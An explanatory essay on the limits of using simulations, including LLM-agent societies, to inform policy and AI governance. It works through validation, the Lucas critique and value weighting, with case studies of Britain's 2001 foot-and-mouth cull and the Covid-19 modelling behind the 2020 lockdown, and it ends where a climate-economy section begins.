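# Can large-scale simulation legitimately ground decisions about AI governance and ethics?

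## What it means to base a decision on a simulation

A simulation is a computer model run forward in time to show what would follow from a policy under given assumptions. Governments use simulations to compare policies before choosing one. For example, epidemiologists estimate how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, and finance ministries work out which households would lose from a tax reform. More recently, researchers have built simulations whose actors run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and have proposed using the results to choose rules for AI.

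A country that locks down never learns what would have happened without a lockdown. It can only estimate this counterfactual. A simulation provides an estimate based on written assumptions. Epstein (2008) points out in *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using a model, but an unwritten one whose assumptions nobody can inspect. Other people can rerun a written model and see how changing an assumption affects the result. This is a good argument for writing models down, but it doesn't show that any particular model is believable.

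### The kinds of model

A compartment model sorts a population into groups by stage of disease and calculates the flow between them. The simplest version, which Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, set out, has three groups: susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R). In a population of N people, the infectious group changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

where β is the rate of contacts that pass on the infection and γ is the rate of recovery. The ratio β/γ, called R₀, is the number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. With β at 0.5 per day and γ at 0.25, R₀ is 2, and the epidemic eventually infects about 80% of the population. A lockdown that cuts β to 0.2 brings R₀ down to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. But the equation contains nothing about how far a lockdown cuts β. Somebody has to put that number in, and it largely decides the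 answer.

This simple version also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Individual-based epidemic models drop that assumption and track each simulated person separately. One Covid-19 model in *A Systematic Review of Spatial Epidemiological Modeling Approaches* gave people ages, medical conditions, daily routines and differing willingness to keep their distance. The added detail need not change the answer, because according to the same review, such a model can be nearly equivalent to a spatial compartment model.

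Individual-based epidemic models are a kind of agent-based model, in which many actors follow behavioural rules and the overall outcome arises from their interaction. The classic example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Simulated residents of two types want some minimum share of their neighbours to be of their own type, and they move if the share is lower. Even a mild preference produces sharply divided neighbourhoods, which no resident wanted.

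Microsimulation applies a policy's rules to records of individual people or households, which do not interact, and adds up the results. EUROMOD, which the University of Essex and the European Commission develop together, takes survey data on incomes, jobs and family members, applies each country's tax and benefit rules, and calculates each household's income after taxes and benefits. It is a static model, so people's work and earnings stay the same in it when their taxes change.

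Climate-economy models combine a model of economic growth with a model of how emissions warm the planet. A "damage function" converts warming into lost income, so a modeller can compare the cost of cutting emissions now with the harm this would avoid later. Much of that harm would fall on people not yet born, and the result depends heavily on how much weight the modeller gives them.

The newest of these actors, the LLM agent, uses a language model to make choices and produce words. A modeller describes a character (for example, a 58-year-old nurse who distrusts online news), adds a record of earlier events, presents a situation and asks for a response. The program then carries that response into the next step. An agent society puts many LLM agents together over time under shared rules. A simulated citizen is usually simpler. It is an LLM that receives the traits of a person or group and answers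 questions as they would. When it copies one real person, researchers call it a digital twin.

With LLM agents, modellers don't have to write a rule for every situation, so they can simulate subjects that nobody could previously put into equations. The drawback, Chen (2026) explains in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, is that the path from assumption to outcome is hidden inside the language model, whereas anyone can read Schelling's rule and trace the segregation back to it. Li and Tao (2026) add in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that an agent can talk convincingly in character while making decisions by a process quite unlike a human's.

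### Four uses of a simulation

What a simulation has to get right depends on how people use it. Suppose a government is considering a law that would fine anyone who publishes AI-generated text without labeling it. The government could use a simulation of readers and publishers in four ways.

Analysts could use the simulation to explore possibilities, varying the share of publishers who obey the duty and the attention readers give to labels, and looking for surprises. They might find that when half of publishers ignore the duty, readers end up trusting the wrong half. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), a RAND report for the US Army, treats each such run as an experiment on the model rather than a prediction. The study produces an argument that people can then assess by other means. Exploration therefore requires little of the model beyond plausible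 assumptions that everyone can see.

Forecasting effects is more demanding. If the ministry announces that the duty will cut the number of deceived readers by 30% within two years, the model has to be accurate about that quantity, over that period, under a rule that does not yet exist. The ministry also needs a realistic range of error for the forecast.

The ministry could go further and have a program search for the best rule. The program tries ten thousand versions of the duty, with different fines, label sizes and exemptions, and ranks them by an objective function, the formula that scores outcomes and so defines which policy counts as best. Somebody has to defend that formula. The forecasts also have to hold across all ten thousand versions, including ones far from anything a country has tried. If the model overrates some versions by chance, those versions will tend to rank near the top,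 and the winner will usually do worse than forecast.

Last, the simulation could stand in for people's judgement or consent. For example, the ministry could ask 5,000 simulated citizens about the duty, find that 62% approve, and report public support without consulting the public. Even perfect accuracy may not be enough here, because correctly predicting how someone would vote is different from having their vote. Whether a simulation can ever have that authority is a question for political philosophy as much as for statistics. Researchers who simulate AI policies tend to disclaim this use. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) says that simulations "should support, never replace, decision-makers".

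Studies that begin as exploration are often later presented in speeches as forecasts. Bankes blamed most of the trouble with policy models on this confusion, and warned that the models can "provide scientific costume for points of view that are self-serving". Chen thinks LLM agents make this confusion more likely, because a user who asks a question and gets a fluent reply will judge that reply, whereas a user of an older model would have adjusted the sliders and compared many runs.

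### Checking a model

Modellers use several kinds of check, which people outside the field often confuse. Verification checks whether the program does what its design specifies. If the design sets the fine at €1,000 and the code applies €100, verification should reveal the error. Calibration means adjusting a model's settings until its output matches known data. For the epidemic model above, Huang and Morris describe the simplest method, which is to run the equations with many values of β and γ and keep the pair whose curves lie closest to the recorded cases. Validation means testing the model against evidence not used to build or calibrate it. (In Britain, the Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the official guidance for government analysts, uses the word more broadly, for checking that an analysis suits its users and its purpose.) A robustness audit means making reasonable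 changes to the design, wording or settings and checking whether the result holds. This matters a great deal for LLM agents, since Li and Tao report that the wording of a character or the length of its memory can decide the outcome without being noticed.

A model can pass one test and fail a closely related one. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) describes research comparing simulated survey respondents, or "silicon samples", with real ones. The simulated answers can match broad averages while varying too little. A ministry might be content with such answers if it wanted the average view of labelling, but it would miss an angry minority if it were looking for one.

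Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists and other modellers called validation essential in some papers and impossible in others. The best-known argument that it is impossible comes from Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They use "verify" to mean showing that a model is true, which is a stronger sense than programmers use. They argue that nobody can verify a model of an open system, one in which unknown inputs and outside events can affect the result. Groundwater, the climate and the economy are all open systems.

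Their argument starts from logic. A correct model's output will match the data, but a wrong model's output can match too, for instance when two errors cancel out, so a match does not show that the model is right. Suppose complaints about deceptive AI text fell by a fifth after some newspapers began labelling it voluntarily. In one model, the labels caused the fall; in another, readers had grown more wary. Both fit the record perfectly, but the first implies that a legal duty to label would bring a further large drop, and the second implies that it would do almost nothing.

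Holding back some data for a later test helps less than one might hope. Oreskes and colleagues observe that the first comparison with the held-back data usually goes badly, so modellers adjust the settings again. The test then becomes more calibration, and the model has what Oreskes and colleagues call "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five groundwater models that scientists revisited years later. None had predicted the future accurately, in some cases because a short run of data had not covered the conditions that came next. Five groundwater models are a small sample and prove nothing about tax or AI policy, but they show that a model can match history well and still forecast badly.

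Oreskes and colleagues accept that by this standard nobody can verify any scientific theory. A model can still be confirmed by degrees, and the confirmation grows with the number and variety of tests the model has passed. So their argument doesn't forbid governments to use models, but it does rule out calling a model "validated" to end debate. The modeller still has to show how closely the model matches the world and where the match ends.

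### When people respond to the rule

Unlike groundwater, people learn about new policies and adjust their behaviour. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas showed why this undermines even a model with an excellent forecasting record. A model's equations summarise decisions that people made under the old policy, given what they expected at the time. A new policy changes what they expect, so it changes the equations too.

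His most famous example concerns inflation. Economists had observed that output tended to run high when inflation was high, and many models treated this as a trade that governments could make. In Lucas's account, a firm sees the price of its own product before it can judge prices in general. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each firm mistakes part of the rise for extra demand and produces more. Only the surprise matters:

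output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and inflation has varied around 2% for many years, so firms expect 2%. In years of 4% inflation, the 2-point surprise puts output 1% above trend. An economist who fits a line to these data can forecast next year's output fairly well. The same line would wrongly predict that steady inflation of 6% keeps output 2% above trend permanently. Under that policy, firms come to expect 6%, the surprise disappears, and output returns to trend. (If the policy also makes inflation more erratic, firms learn to respond less to price rises, and k itself shrinks.) The model's accurate forecasts were therefore no evidence about what the policy would do.

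A simulation of the labelling duty has the same weakness. Today, readers can infer nothing from a missing label. Once the law requires labels, they may assume that a human wrote any unlabelled text, which would make fraudsters who ignore the law more believable. A model calibrated on voluntary labels has no data on this change in readers' assumptions.

Economists have tried to get around the Lucas critique. *Economic World Model* (2026) recounts how it led them to build models up from individual decisions, in the hope that people's underlying preferences stay the same when policy changes. This assumption is more defensible than the one it replaced. Others argue that small changes are safe. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relays the view that the public may take a long time to notice a modest shift in interest-rate policy. Lucas doubted that people react slowly, since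 an openly temporary tax surcharge changes spending habits at once, and people are likely to notice a new AI law that ministers announce on television. LLM agents offer another route, because they can react to a rule that the modeller describes to them. *LLM Economist* (2025) lets simulated taxpayers vote on who sets the tax rules and presents this as mitigating the critique. The simulated taxpayers do adapt, but the simulation alone cannot show whether they adapt as real taxpayers would.

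Lucas still thought economists could estimate the effects of stable rules that people understand, and that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

Even then, nobody can check the forecast by comparing it with outcomes. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) note in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that this test, the usual one in machine learning, breaks down because the counterfactual never happens. A government can, however, try the labelling duty in a few regions first and compare them with the rest. This gives evidence about the actual rule, although readers may treat a local experiment differently from a national law.

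### Where values enter

Suppose all these problems were solved and the forecasts were exact. The simulation still could not rank policies without a normative assumption: a judgement about what matters, and how much, that is built into a model or its score. Take two invented versions of the labelling duty, a narrow one for news and political advertising and a broad one for all published text, with these yearly effects:

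| | Narrow duty | Broad duty |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptions prevented | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost to publishers | €10 million | €40 million |
| Human writers wrongly accused of using AI | 1,000 | 9,000 |

Suppose an analyst values each prevented deception at €500 and subtracts the cost to publishers. The narrow duty then has a net benefit of €20 million and the broad duty €10 million. If a colleague values each prevented deception at €1,000 instead, the broad duty comes out ahead, €60 million to €50 million. The ranking changes at €750, and no amount of data about readers can show whether the right value is above or below that. Neither analyst has counted the writers who are wrongly accused. Subtracting €2,000 for each of them from the colleague's totals puts the narrow duty ahead again, €48 million to €42 million.

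Although the forecasts never changed, the ranking flipped twice, once because of a weight and once because of the list of outcomes. Adding everything up was also a judgement, since a sum lets enough small benefits to readers outweigh serious harm to a few writers. Deciding how much future years count is another. Lucas describes a common form of score in which analysts multiply each future year's well-being by a discount factor raised to the number of years from now. Even a factor of 0.97 counts well-being a century from now at about 5% of today's.

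### Four questions for any case

Judging a decision based on a simulation requires knowing what kind of model was used and for what purpose, since a model that is useful for exploration may have no evidence to support its forecasts. It also requires knowing how the model was tested. A fit to past data is some evidence, a successful prediction of new data is stronger, and evidence from a real change in the rules is strongest.

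A simulation's value judgements can be in its objective function, but also in the choice of scenarios and of whose losses to record. Luo and colleagues observe that these choices are largely invisible by the time the simulation's output reaches a legislature.

British guidance gives officials some ways to challenge one another when a decision is based on a simulation. The Government Analysis Function asks analysts to log every assumption, with the names of whoever made it and whoever signed it off, and requires a check by someone independent of the analyst. Luo and colleagues want the people a policy affects to be able to challenge decisions too. They call for giving these people a say in the scenarios and outcomes before modellers build anything, results in plain language, and a formal way to dispute those results.

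## Epidemic models in Britain: foot-and-mouth in 2001 and Covid-19 in 2020

Twice this century, British ministers have taken drastic action against an epidemic after seeing projections from modellers at Imperial College London. In 2001, the government ordered the slaughter of apparently healthy animals on farms next to those infected with foot-and-mouth, a highly infectious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. In 2020, it ordered people to stay at home because of Covid-19. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial, worked on the models both times. People still argue about what would have happened without the slaughter or with an earlier lockdown, and much of the evidence they use comes from other models.

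### How the models led to the neighbour cull

A laboratory confirmed the first case on 20 February 2001. By then, sheep sold through livestock markets had already carried the virus to at least 57 farms. The agriculture ministry responded in the traditional way, by banning livestock movements, killing the animals on infected farms, and tracing and killing animals that had been in contact with them.

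By mid-March the ministry's modellers doubted that this would be enough. According to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), they advised on 12 March that around two-thirds of infected farms might be undetected at any given time. The next day the ministry began sending its data to researchers at Imperial, Edinburgh and Cambridge. On 21 March epidemiologists warned that cases would keep growing exponentially, reaching about 1,000 newly infected farms a day by mid-May in the worst case.

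Most new infections appeared close to old ones, and the modellers estimated that a farm within 1.5 kilometres of an infected one had a 17% chance of catching the virus later. Vets could recognise the disease only once animals fell ill, by which time the farm might have infected others. The proposed remedy, killing the animals on neighbouring farms at once, would remove these hidden infections and leave the virus fewer farms to reach. By the modellers' estimate, though, about five in six of the farms within 1.5 kilometres would never have caught the disease.

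The academic modellers calculated that rapid slaughter on infected farms and on those within 1.5 kilometres would cut the epidemic by two-thirds. The ministry's team thought that quicker slaughter and a cull of neighbouring farms might halve an epidemic that could otherwise reach 4,000 cases. On 23 March the government adopted a policy later called the 24/48-hour rule. Officials were to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of the farmer's report, and those on adjoining ("contiguous") farms within 48 hours of confirmation. It took effect on 27 March. Two days later, with more data and a refined model, the Imperial team lowered its worst case from 1,000 cases a day to about 400.

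Foot-and-mouth infected 2,026 farms, and officials killed animals on some 8,600 others as a precaution. About 6.5 million animals died, including more than two million that farmers could not move or feed because of the movement ban.

### Whether the cull ended the epidemic

Confirmed cases peaked on 30 March, three days after the rule took effect, and at first fell slightly faster than the Imperial team had projected. The government's Chief Scientific Adviser, David King, credited the neighbour cull with helping to bring the disease under control.

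Critics object that a farm confirmed as infected at the end of March had caught the virus some time before. When the ministry's epidemiologists estimated the date of each infection, they found that infections had peaked around 18 March, 11 days before confirmations did. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Destructive tension* that the movement ban and traditional slaughter had controlled the spread seven days before the neighbour cull began. At a 2002 debate summarised by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2002), one participant cited the epidemiologist Richard Doll's rule that an effect has to follow its supposed cause at a suitable interval.

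There is also evidence that the warning of exponential growth was too gloomy. Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, fitted the cumulative number of cases, C, to the equation

dC/dt = rCᵖ

where r sets the speed of growth and p its shape. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is below 1, the epidemic still grows but takes longer and longer to double. With only 10 to 15 days of data, they could not tell the two apart. With 20 days or more, p came out at about 0.6, which means that cases rose roughly with time to the power of 2.5. Slowing growth doesn't prove that the epidemic was about to turn, but a projection that extends exponential growth for two months will overshoot badly if growth is already slowing.

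King replied that the cull could make infections appear to peak earlier than they did. Suppose a farm caught the virus on 25 March and would have shown symptoms on 30 March. Without the cull, it would have entered the records as an infection of 25 March. If officials killed its animals on 28 March, before any symptoms appeared, the infection was never recorded. The cull therefore reduced the number of infections recorded for dates before it began.

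This effect is real, but it extends back only as far as the delay between infection and detection. That delay is five days in King's example, while the estimated peak came about nine days before the rule began. The delay was longer in sheep, whose symptoms are easy to miss, so his argument may account for most of the gap or only part of it. The critics' evidence is also less direct than it looks, because epidemiologists inferred the infection dates afterwards.

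The ministry has laboratory results for only 5% of the contiguous farms whose animals were slaughtered, and these were not a random sample. About 30% of the tested farms were positive, which the National Audit Office considers likely to overstate infection, since many of the tests were on animals that already looked ill. Later analyses put the infected share of pre-emptively culled farms as low as a few per cent. Random sampling during the cull would have given both sides a better estimate of that share, although tests can miss very recent infections.

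Some of the criticism concerns the models themselves. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) describes a culling policy "driven by unvalidated predictive models". Alex Donaldson ran the Pirbright Laboratory, which tested samples for the disease, and sat on King's scientific advisory group. In *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (2016), he accepts the 24-hour target, because earlier outbreaks had shown that fast slaughter on infected farms works, but rejects the 48-hour target. He writes that the Imperial model ignored which species a farm kept, although cattle, sheep and pigs differ greatly in how much virus they emit and how much it takes to infect them. It also assumed that a whole herd caught the virus at once and emitted the maximum amount until slaughter. Both simplifications would exaggerate the danger to neighbouring farms.

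### A defence made of simulations

The most detailed defence of the cull comes from Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*. They adapted a model that other researchers, two of them among the 2009 authors, had built during the epidemic. It tracks every livestock farm in Great Britain. The rate at which an infected farm i infects a healthy farm j is

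rate = (susceptibility of j's animals) × (infectiousness of i's animals) × K(distance)

where K falls as the farms get further apart. Cattle and sheep have separate values, which meets part of Donaldson's objection. The researchers set these values so that the simulated epidemic resembled that of 2001, and then reran it with different policies for neighbouring farms.

| Simulated policy | Farms losing animals (95% range) | Average length in days |
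|---|---|---|
| No routine cull of neighbours | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 |
| Cull aimed at lowest-risk neighbours | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 |
| Cull of neighbours chosen at random | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 |
| Cull of all neighbours | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 |
| Cull of all farms within 0.8 km instead | 11,125 (8,620–13,845) | 137 |

In the real epidemic, 10,598 farms lost animals. Officials tended to pick small sheep farms, which were at relatively low risk, so Tildesley and colleagues place the actual policy between the low-risk and random versions of the neighbour cull. By that estimate, the cull still saved roughly 1,700 to 2,700 farms on average. The ranges with and without the cull overlap, so a single epidemic without it could by chance have been smaller than one with it.

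This defence itself relies on a simulation. Nobody observed the 2001 epidemic without the cull, and the figure of 13,145 depends on the same kind of assumptions about spread between farms that the critics dispute. The researchers estimated that spread from an epidemic in which the movement ban, faster slaughter and the neighbour cull overlapped, which makes it hard to separate their effects. If the model overestimates spread between neighbouring farms, it will also overestimate the benefit of culling on those farms, even if it closely fits the 2001 data.

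The simulated alternative also leaves everything else as it was. Donaldson complains that the cull diverted scarce vets from more urgent work, so without it they might have reached infected farms sooner. The simulation study includes a run with no neighbour cull but with all other slaughter on time. In that run 11,894 farms lose their animals, which is about 1,300 more than in reality, compared with 2,500 more when only the neighbour cull is removed. Nobody knows whether the vets could have met those deadlines, but much of the cull's estimated benefit depends on assuming that they would have been no faster without it.

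The choice of alternative matters even more in a claim on the University of Warwick's website, where modellers state that more than three times as many farms would have been affected if officials had killed animals only on infected farms. That scenario removes both the neighbour cull and the traditional slaughter of animals that had been in contact with infection, which hardly anyone opposed. The larger figure is therefore not stronger evidence for the neighbour cull than the increase of about a quarter.

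The best policy also depends on what the model is set to minimise. Tildesley and colleagues mainly count farms that lose their animals, and by that measure culling all neighbours is best. Killing everything within 0.8 kilometres empties 1,900 more farms but ends the epidemic about two months sooner, and the researchers leave that choice to policymakers. A hotel owner in Cumbria might well have chosen the shorter epidemic, as tourism suffered the largest financial losses of any industry. The conclusion varies by place too. In simulated outbreaks that start in Devon, culling neighbours cuts the average loss from 1,029 farms to 469, while in Surrey it raises it from 30 to 32. If officials vaccinate, culling neighbours tends to increase the losses. Donaldson recalls that King's advisers unanimously favoured vaccinating 200,000 cattle in Cumbria and letting them live, but the farmers' union and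 the food industry resisted, and it never happened.

### Picking out the right farms

Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008) tested the same type of model more stringently in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*. They calibrated it to regional totals, such as the number of infected farms in Devon, then checked whether it identified which individual farms were infected, information the calibration had not used.

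Over the whole epidemic, the model correctly classified 92% of farms as infected, culled or untouched. But most farms in Britain were untouched, so by the study's own counts, a forecast that no farm would be affected would have scored almost 95%. The model identified only between 5 and 15% of the farms that reported infection, depending on the period. A run started on 23 February identified about one in eight.

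The researchers still consider the model sound, because chance plays a large part in which farms catch the virus, and even a perfect model cannot predict a chance event such as the next throw of a die. To estimate how much chance was involved, they compared pairs of runs of the model with identical settings. One run identified only 13.5% of the farms infected in the other, hardly better than the 12% the model managed against the real epidemic.

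That is a reasonable defence against the complaint that 12% is a poor score. It is weaker evidence that the model is right, since a model with too much randomness would also predict its own runs poorly. Tildesley and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores can agree even when a model captures little of the geography, and they point out that theirs matches the general map of cases well. In Cumbria, the worst-hit county, farms infected in the simulation had only about twice the odds of really reporting infection as other farms.

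Predictions of which farms officials would cull fared worse by this standard. The model got 20 to 25% of them right, while separate runs of the model agreed with each other on more than 60% over short periods. The researchers attribute this to real officials deciding case by case, whereas the simulated ones followed a fixed policy. This matters for the defence of the cull, which depends on simulating what officials would have done under a policy they never adopted.

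How much certainty people claimed for these models depended on their audience. For *Wrong, but Useful* (2013), Christley, Mort and colleagues interviewed scientists and officials and compared documents about livestock epidemics. In a scientific paper, one modeller and his co-authors reported that their simulation could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. A year later he co-wrote a report to the government that described farm-level results as too uncertain to be much use. King told a parliamentary inquiry that modelling had projected "what the outcome would be" under different policies, whereas a journal article described the same model as a way to explore those policies.

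### How people could object

The advisory group where Donaldson raised his objections first met on 26 March, three days after the government announced the rule. Donaldson recalls that four teams of modellers dominated the group, and that he and his colleague from Pirbright just listened for long periods.

Farmers had more success. In Devon about a fifth of those affected asked officials to reconsider. Others refused to let slaughter teams in, and the ministry sometimes had to seek a High Court injunction. Officials eventually spared about a seventh of the designated neighbouring farms. The Welsh rural affairs minister had insisted from the start that a local vet assess each farm, and from 26 April the ministry allowed this elsewhere for cattle and some rare sheep. A farmer had about two days to mount a challenge, which could save a particular herd but gave farmers no say over how far infection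 could spread in the model or what counted as a loss.

### Imperial's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson and colleagues published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. It used an individual-based model, later named CovidSim, that Ferguson had written more than 13 years earlier to study influenza.

The program fills a map of the country with simulated people whose ages and households match census data, and assigns them to schools and workplaces. Infected people can pass on the virus at home, at school or work, and in the wider community, with about a third of infections in each setting. The researchers set R₀ at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. They assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, that 4.4% would need hospital care, and that 30% of hospital patients would need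 intensive care.

Imperial College London's Report 9 projected that if nobody did anything, 81% of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. These death tolls depend little on the simulation's details. Multiplying Britain's population by 81% and then by the assumed fatality rate of 0.9% gives about 470,000. The scenario assumed that people would carry on as normal while hospitals overflowed, which the report called unlikely. Comparing 510,000 with the deaths that followed under lockdown therefore doesn't show whether the model was right.

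The simulation contributed more to the comparison of policies. The researchers assumed how many people would comply with each policy and how their contacts would change. They assumed, for example, that half of households would comply with a request to quarantine when a member fell ill, and that general social distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. They then compared two strategies. "Mitigation" would slow the epidemic by isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding people over 70. It would halve the deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain, but patients would still need at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. "Suppression" would add distancing for everyone and probably school closures, so that each case infected fewer than one other person on average. The country would have to keep these measures in place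 until a vaccine arrived, perhaps for 18 months or more. If it relaxed them whenever intensive-care cases fell and restored them when cases rose, distancing would still be in force about two-thirds of the time.

The report stated that it did not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy, yet it concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". Calling a strategy unviable because it overwhelms hospitals is a value judgement, though most people would probably share it. But the results did not include lost schooling, lost income or loneliness, so ministers had to weigh them by other means.

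### What later tests of the code found

Ferguson described the original program as thousands of lines of undocumented code, and outsiders could not inspect it when the government acted. The team released a cleaned-up version some weeks later. By June 2020 Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, had rerun it and obtained results close to the published ones. This showed that the published results came from the program, but not that the program represented Britain accurately.

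Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, also reproduced the results, then compared the model with later events and found that it would have forecast the first wave well with an R₀ of about 3.5 instead of 2.4. This supports the model's structure, but the value was calibrated after the event, and nobody had settled on 3.5 in March. It also means that Report 9 underestimated how fast the epidemic would spread. Sumption, Knight-Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Parallels, differences and lessons*, make the same point from the death figures. Deaths in Britain were doubling every three days, while the models used the five-day doubling time reported from Wuhan. They suggest that this may have delayed the lockdown. In 2001, by contrast, critics accused the modellers of making the epidemic look worse than it was.

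Rice and colleagues also found that, in their model, adding school closures to some packages of measures increased the eventual number of deaths. Closing schools kept many young people from catching the virus, so more of them were still susceptible when restrictions ended, and a larger second wave then reached the old. This result assumes that no vaccine arrives in time. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, which meant that postponing infections could prevent deaths altogether. The merit of closing schools therefore depended heavily on when a vaccine would arrive, which epidemic models could not predict.

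In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling and colleagues (2021) tested the robustness of CovidSim, which has 940 parameters. They found that the results were most sensitive to 19 of these, and that uncertainty in those 19 grew by up to 300% in the output. The model also matched recorded deaths poorly. They concluded that varying the parameters was not enough to capture the uncertainty, because the model's structure and the choice of scenarios added more. A minister who saw a single figure for each policy would have had little idea how much it could vary.

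### What moved ministers

Many accounts credit Report 9 with changing the government's mind. The government announced voluntary measures the day the report came out, asking people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a compulsory lockdown followed on 23 March. Sumption and colleagues write that "dire" forecasts from the same modelling group seem to have had the greatest influence on decisions in both 2001 and 2020.

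The timing suggests a less direct role. The minutes of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, show that by 27 February it was already planning for a worst case in which 80% of people caught the virus and 1% of those died, which would mean about half a million deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* dates the turning point to 13 March, when it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated and that the existing approach could overwhelm hospitals. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, later told MPs that he and others pressed for a change of plan on 13 and 14 March.

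The Imperial work was still relevant, because Ferguson sat on SAGE and his team's results had reached officials before publication. But officials also had other teams' models, new case numbers and reports from Italian hospitals. Nobody can now say what ministers would have done without Report 9.

### The figure of 23,000

In November 2025, the official Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on the government's decisions. It concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Coverage focused mainly on the number of deaths this would have prevented, about 23,000 in England.

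The number comes from another Imperial model. Knock and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, built a compartment model with added groups for care homes and hospital patients. They fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions and test results from 2020, so it drew on far more evidence than Report 9 could. Then they reran the first wave with the lockdown a week earlier. Deaths fell from about 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400). Even if the model's structure is correct, the earlier lockdown could therefore have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 of the 48,600 deaths.

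Ferguson gave evidence to the Inquiry based on this work, including a 48% reduction in deaths. The Inquiry then subtracted the estimated deaths from the actual ones to get 23,000. In the main body of its report, it wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented that many deaths, and called this an estimate. The executive summary was much firmer, stating that "modelling has established" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%". The shorter summary for the public used the phrase "Modelling shows". Most readers saw the number in these summaries, without its range.

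On 19 February 2026, Ed Humpherson of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, wrote to the Inquiry. He judged that the wording "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how confident anyone could be in the figure and could mislead the public. He had no formal power over the Inquiry's report and offered this as advice. He stressed that the regulator was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions, including those on the timing of the lockdown.

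His other point was that anyone reading the executive summary would think the 23,000 measured the effect of moving only the lockdown, from 23 March to 16 March. Voluntary measures had begun on 16 March, and Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the simulation had started both steps a week earlier, the voluntary measures on 9 March and the lockdown on 16 March. The paper by Knock and colleagues had not spelled this out. If the voluntary measures reduced infections at all, they account for part of the 23,000, and moving only the lockdown would have saved fewer people. Neither the regulator nor the Inquiry has quantified the difference.

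In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepts that "established" was too definitive and that the summary did not convey the uncertainty. He concedes less on the counterfactual, noting that the published paper had not made it clear and maintaining that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". He defends the finding on the timing of the lockdown, arguing that it drew on all the written and oral evidence and that Hallett had used the model only to illustrate it. The Inquiry has since tightened its checks on statistics in summaries and promised to publish the letter alongside the report.

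Connah has a good case on the main finding. While infections are doubling every few days, cutting contacts a week sooner will prevent many deaths in almost any plausible model, and the Inquiry did not need an exact number to say so. The case is weaker on the compulsory lockdown. The Inquiry itself found that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, and a simulation that moves the restrictions and the lockdown together cannot test that possibility.

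Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, criticised the underlying model on this point years before the Inquiry reported. Knock and colleagues had allowed the trend in transmission to change direction only at selected dates, mostly those of government announcements. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model, estimated from the data when transmission changed, and corrected two assumptions about the time from infection to symptoms and from symptoms to hospital. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the original model was not a sound basis for estimating deaths under a different lockdown date. They argued that the earlier, milder measures may have had a much larger effect than Knock and colleagues implied, but did not claim that lockdowns had no effect.

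The dispute closely resembles the one over the cull. In both, a harsh measure came into force near the peak, and critics who reconstructed the infections concluded that the peak came first. In both, researchers close to those whose projections had supported the measure built the model that indicates it worked. This does not prove bias, since few other people have the skills and the data, and Wood and Wit had to use a model too. But agreement between two models is weak evidence when they share the disputed assumption. Rebuilding a rival's model and relaxing that one assumption, as Wood and Wit did, is a much better test. It shows that the figure of 23,000 depends on how far people had already changed their behaviour before the law required it, though it cannot establish how many people would have died.

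## Climate-economy models and the price of a tonne of carbon

The arguments over the cull and the lockdown were mostly about facts that nobody could observe. Climate-economy models also involve many such facts, but much of the disagreement about their results comes from a value judgement about how much a loss in the distant future should count today. In the United States, that judgement and another about whether to count harm to foreigners helped move the official price of a tonne of carbon dioxide from $50 to as little as $1, and then to as much as $380.

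### From emissions to a sum of money

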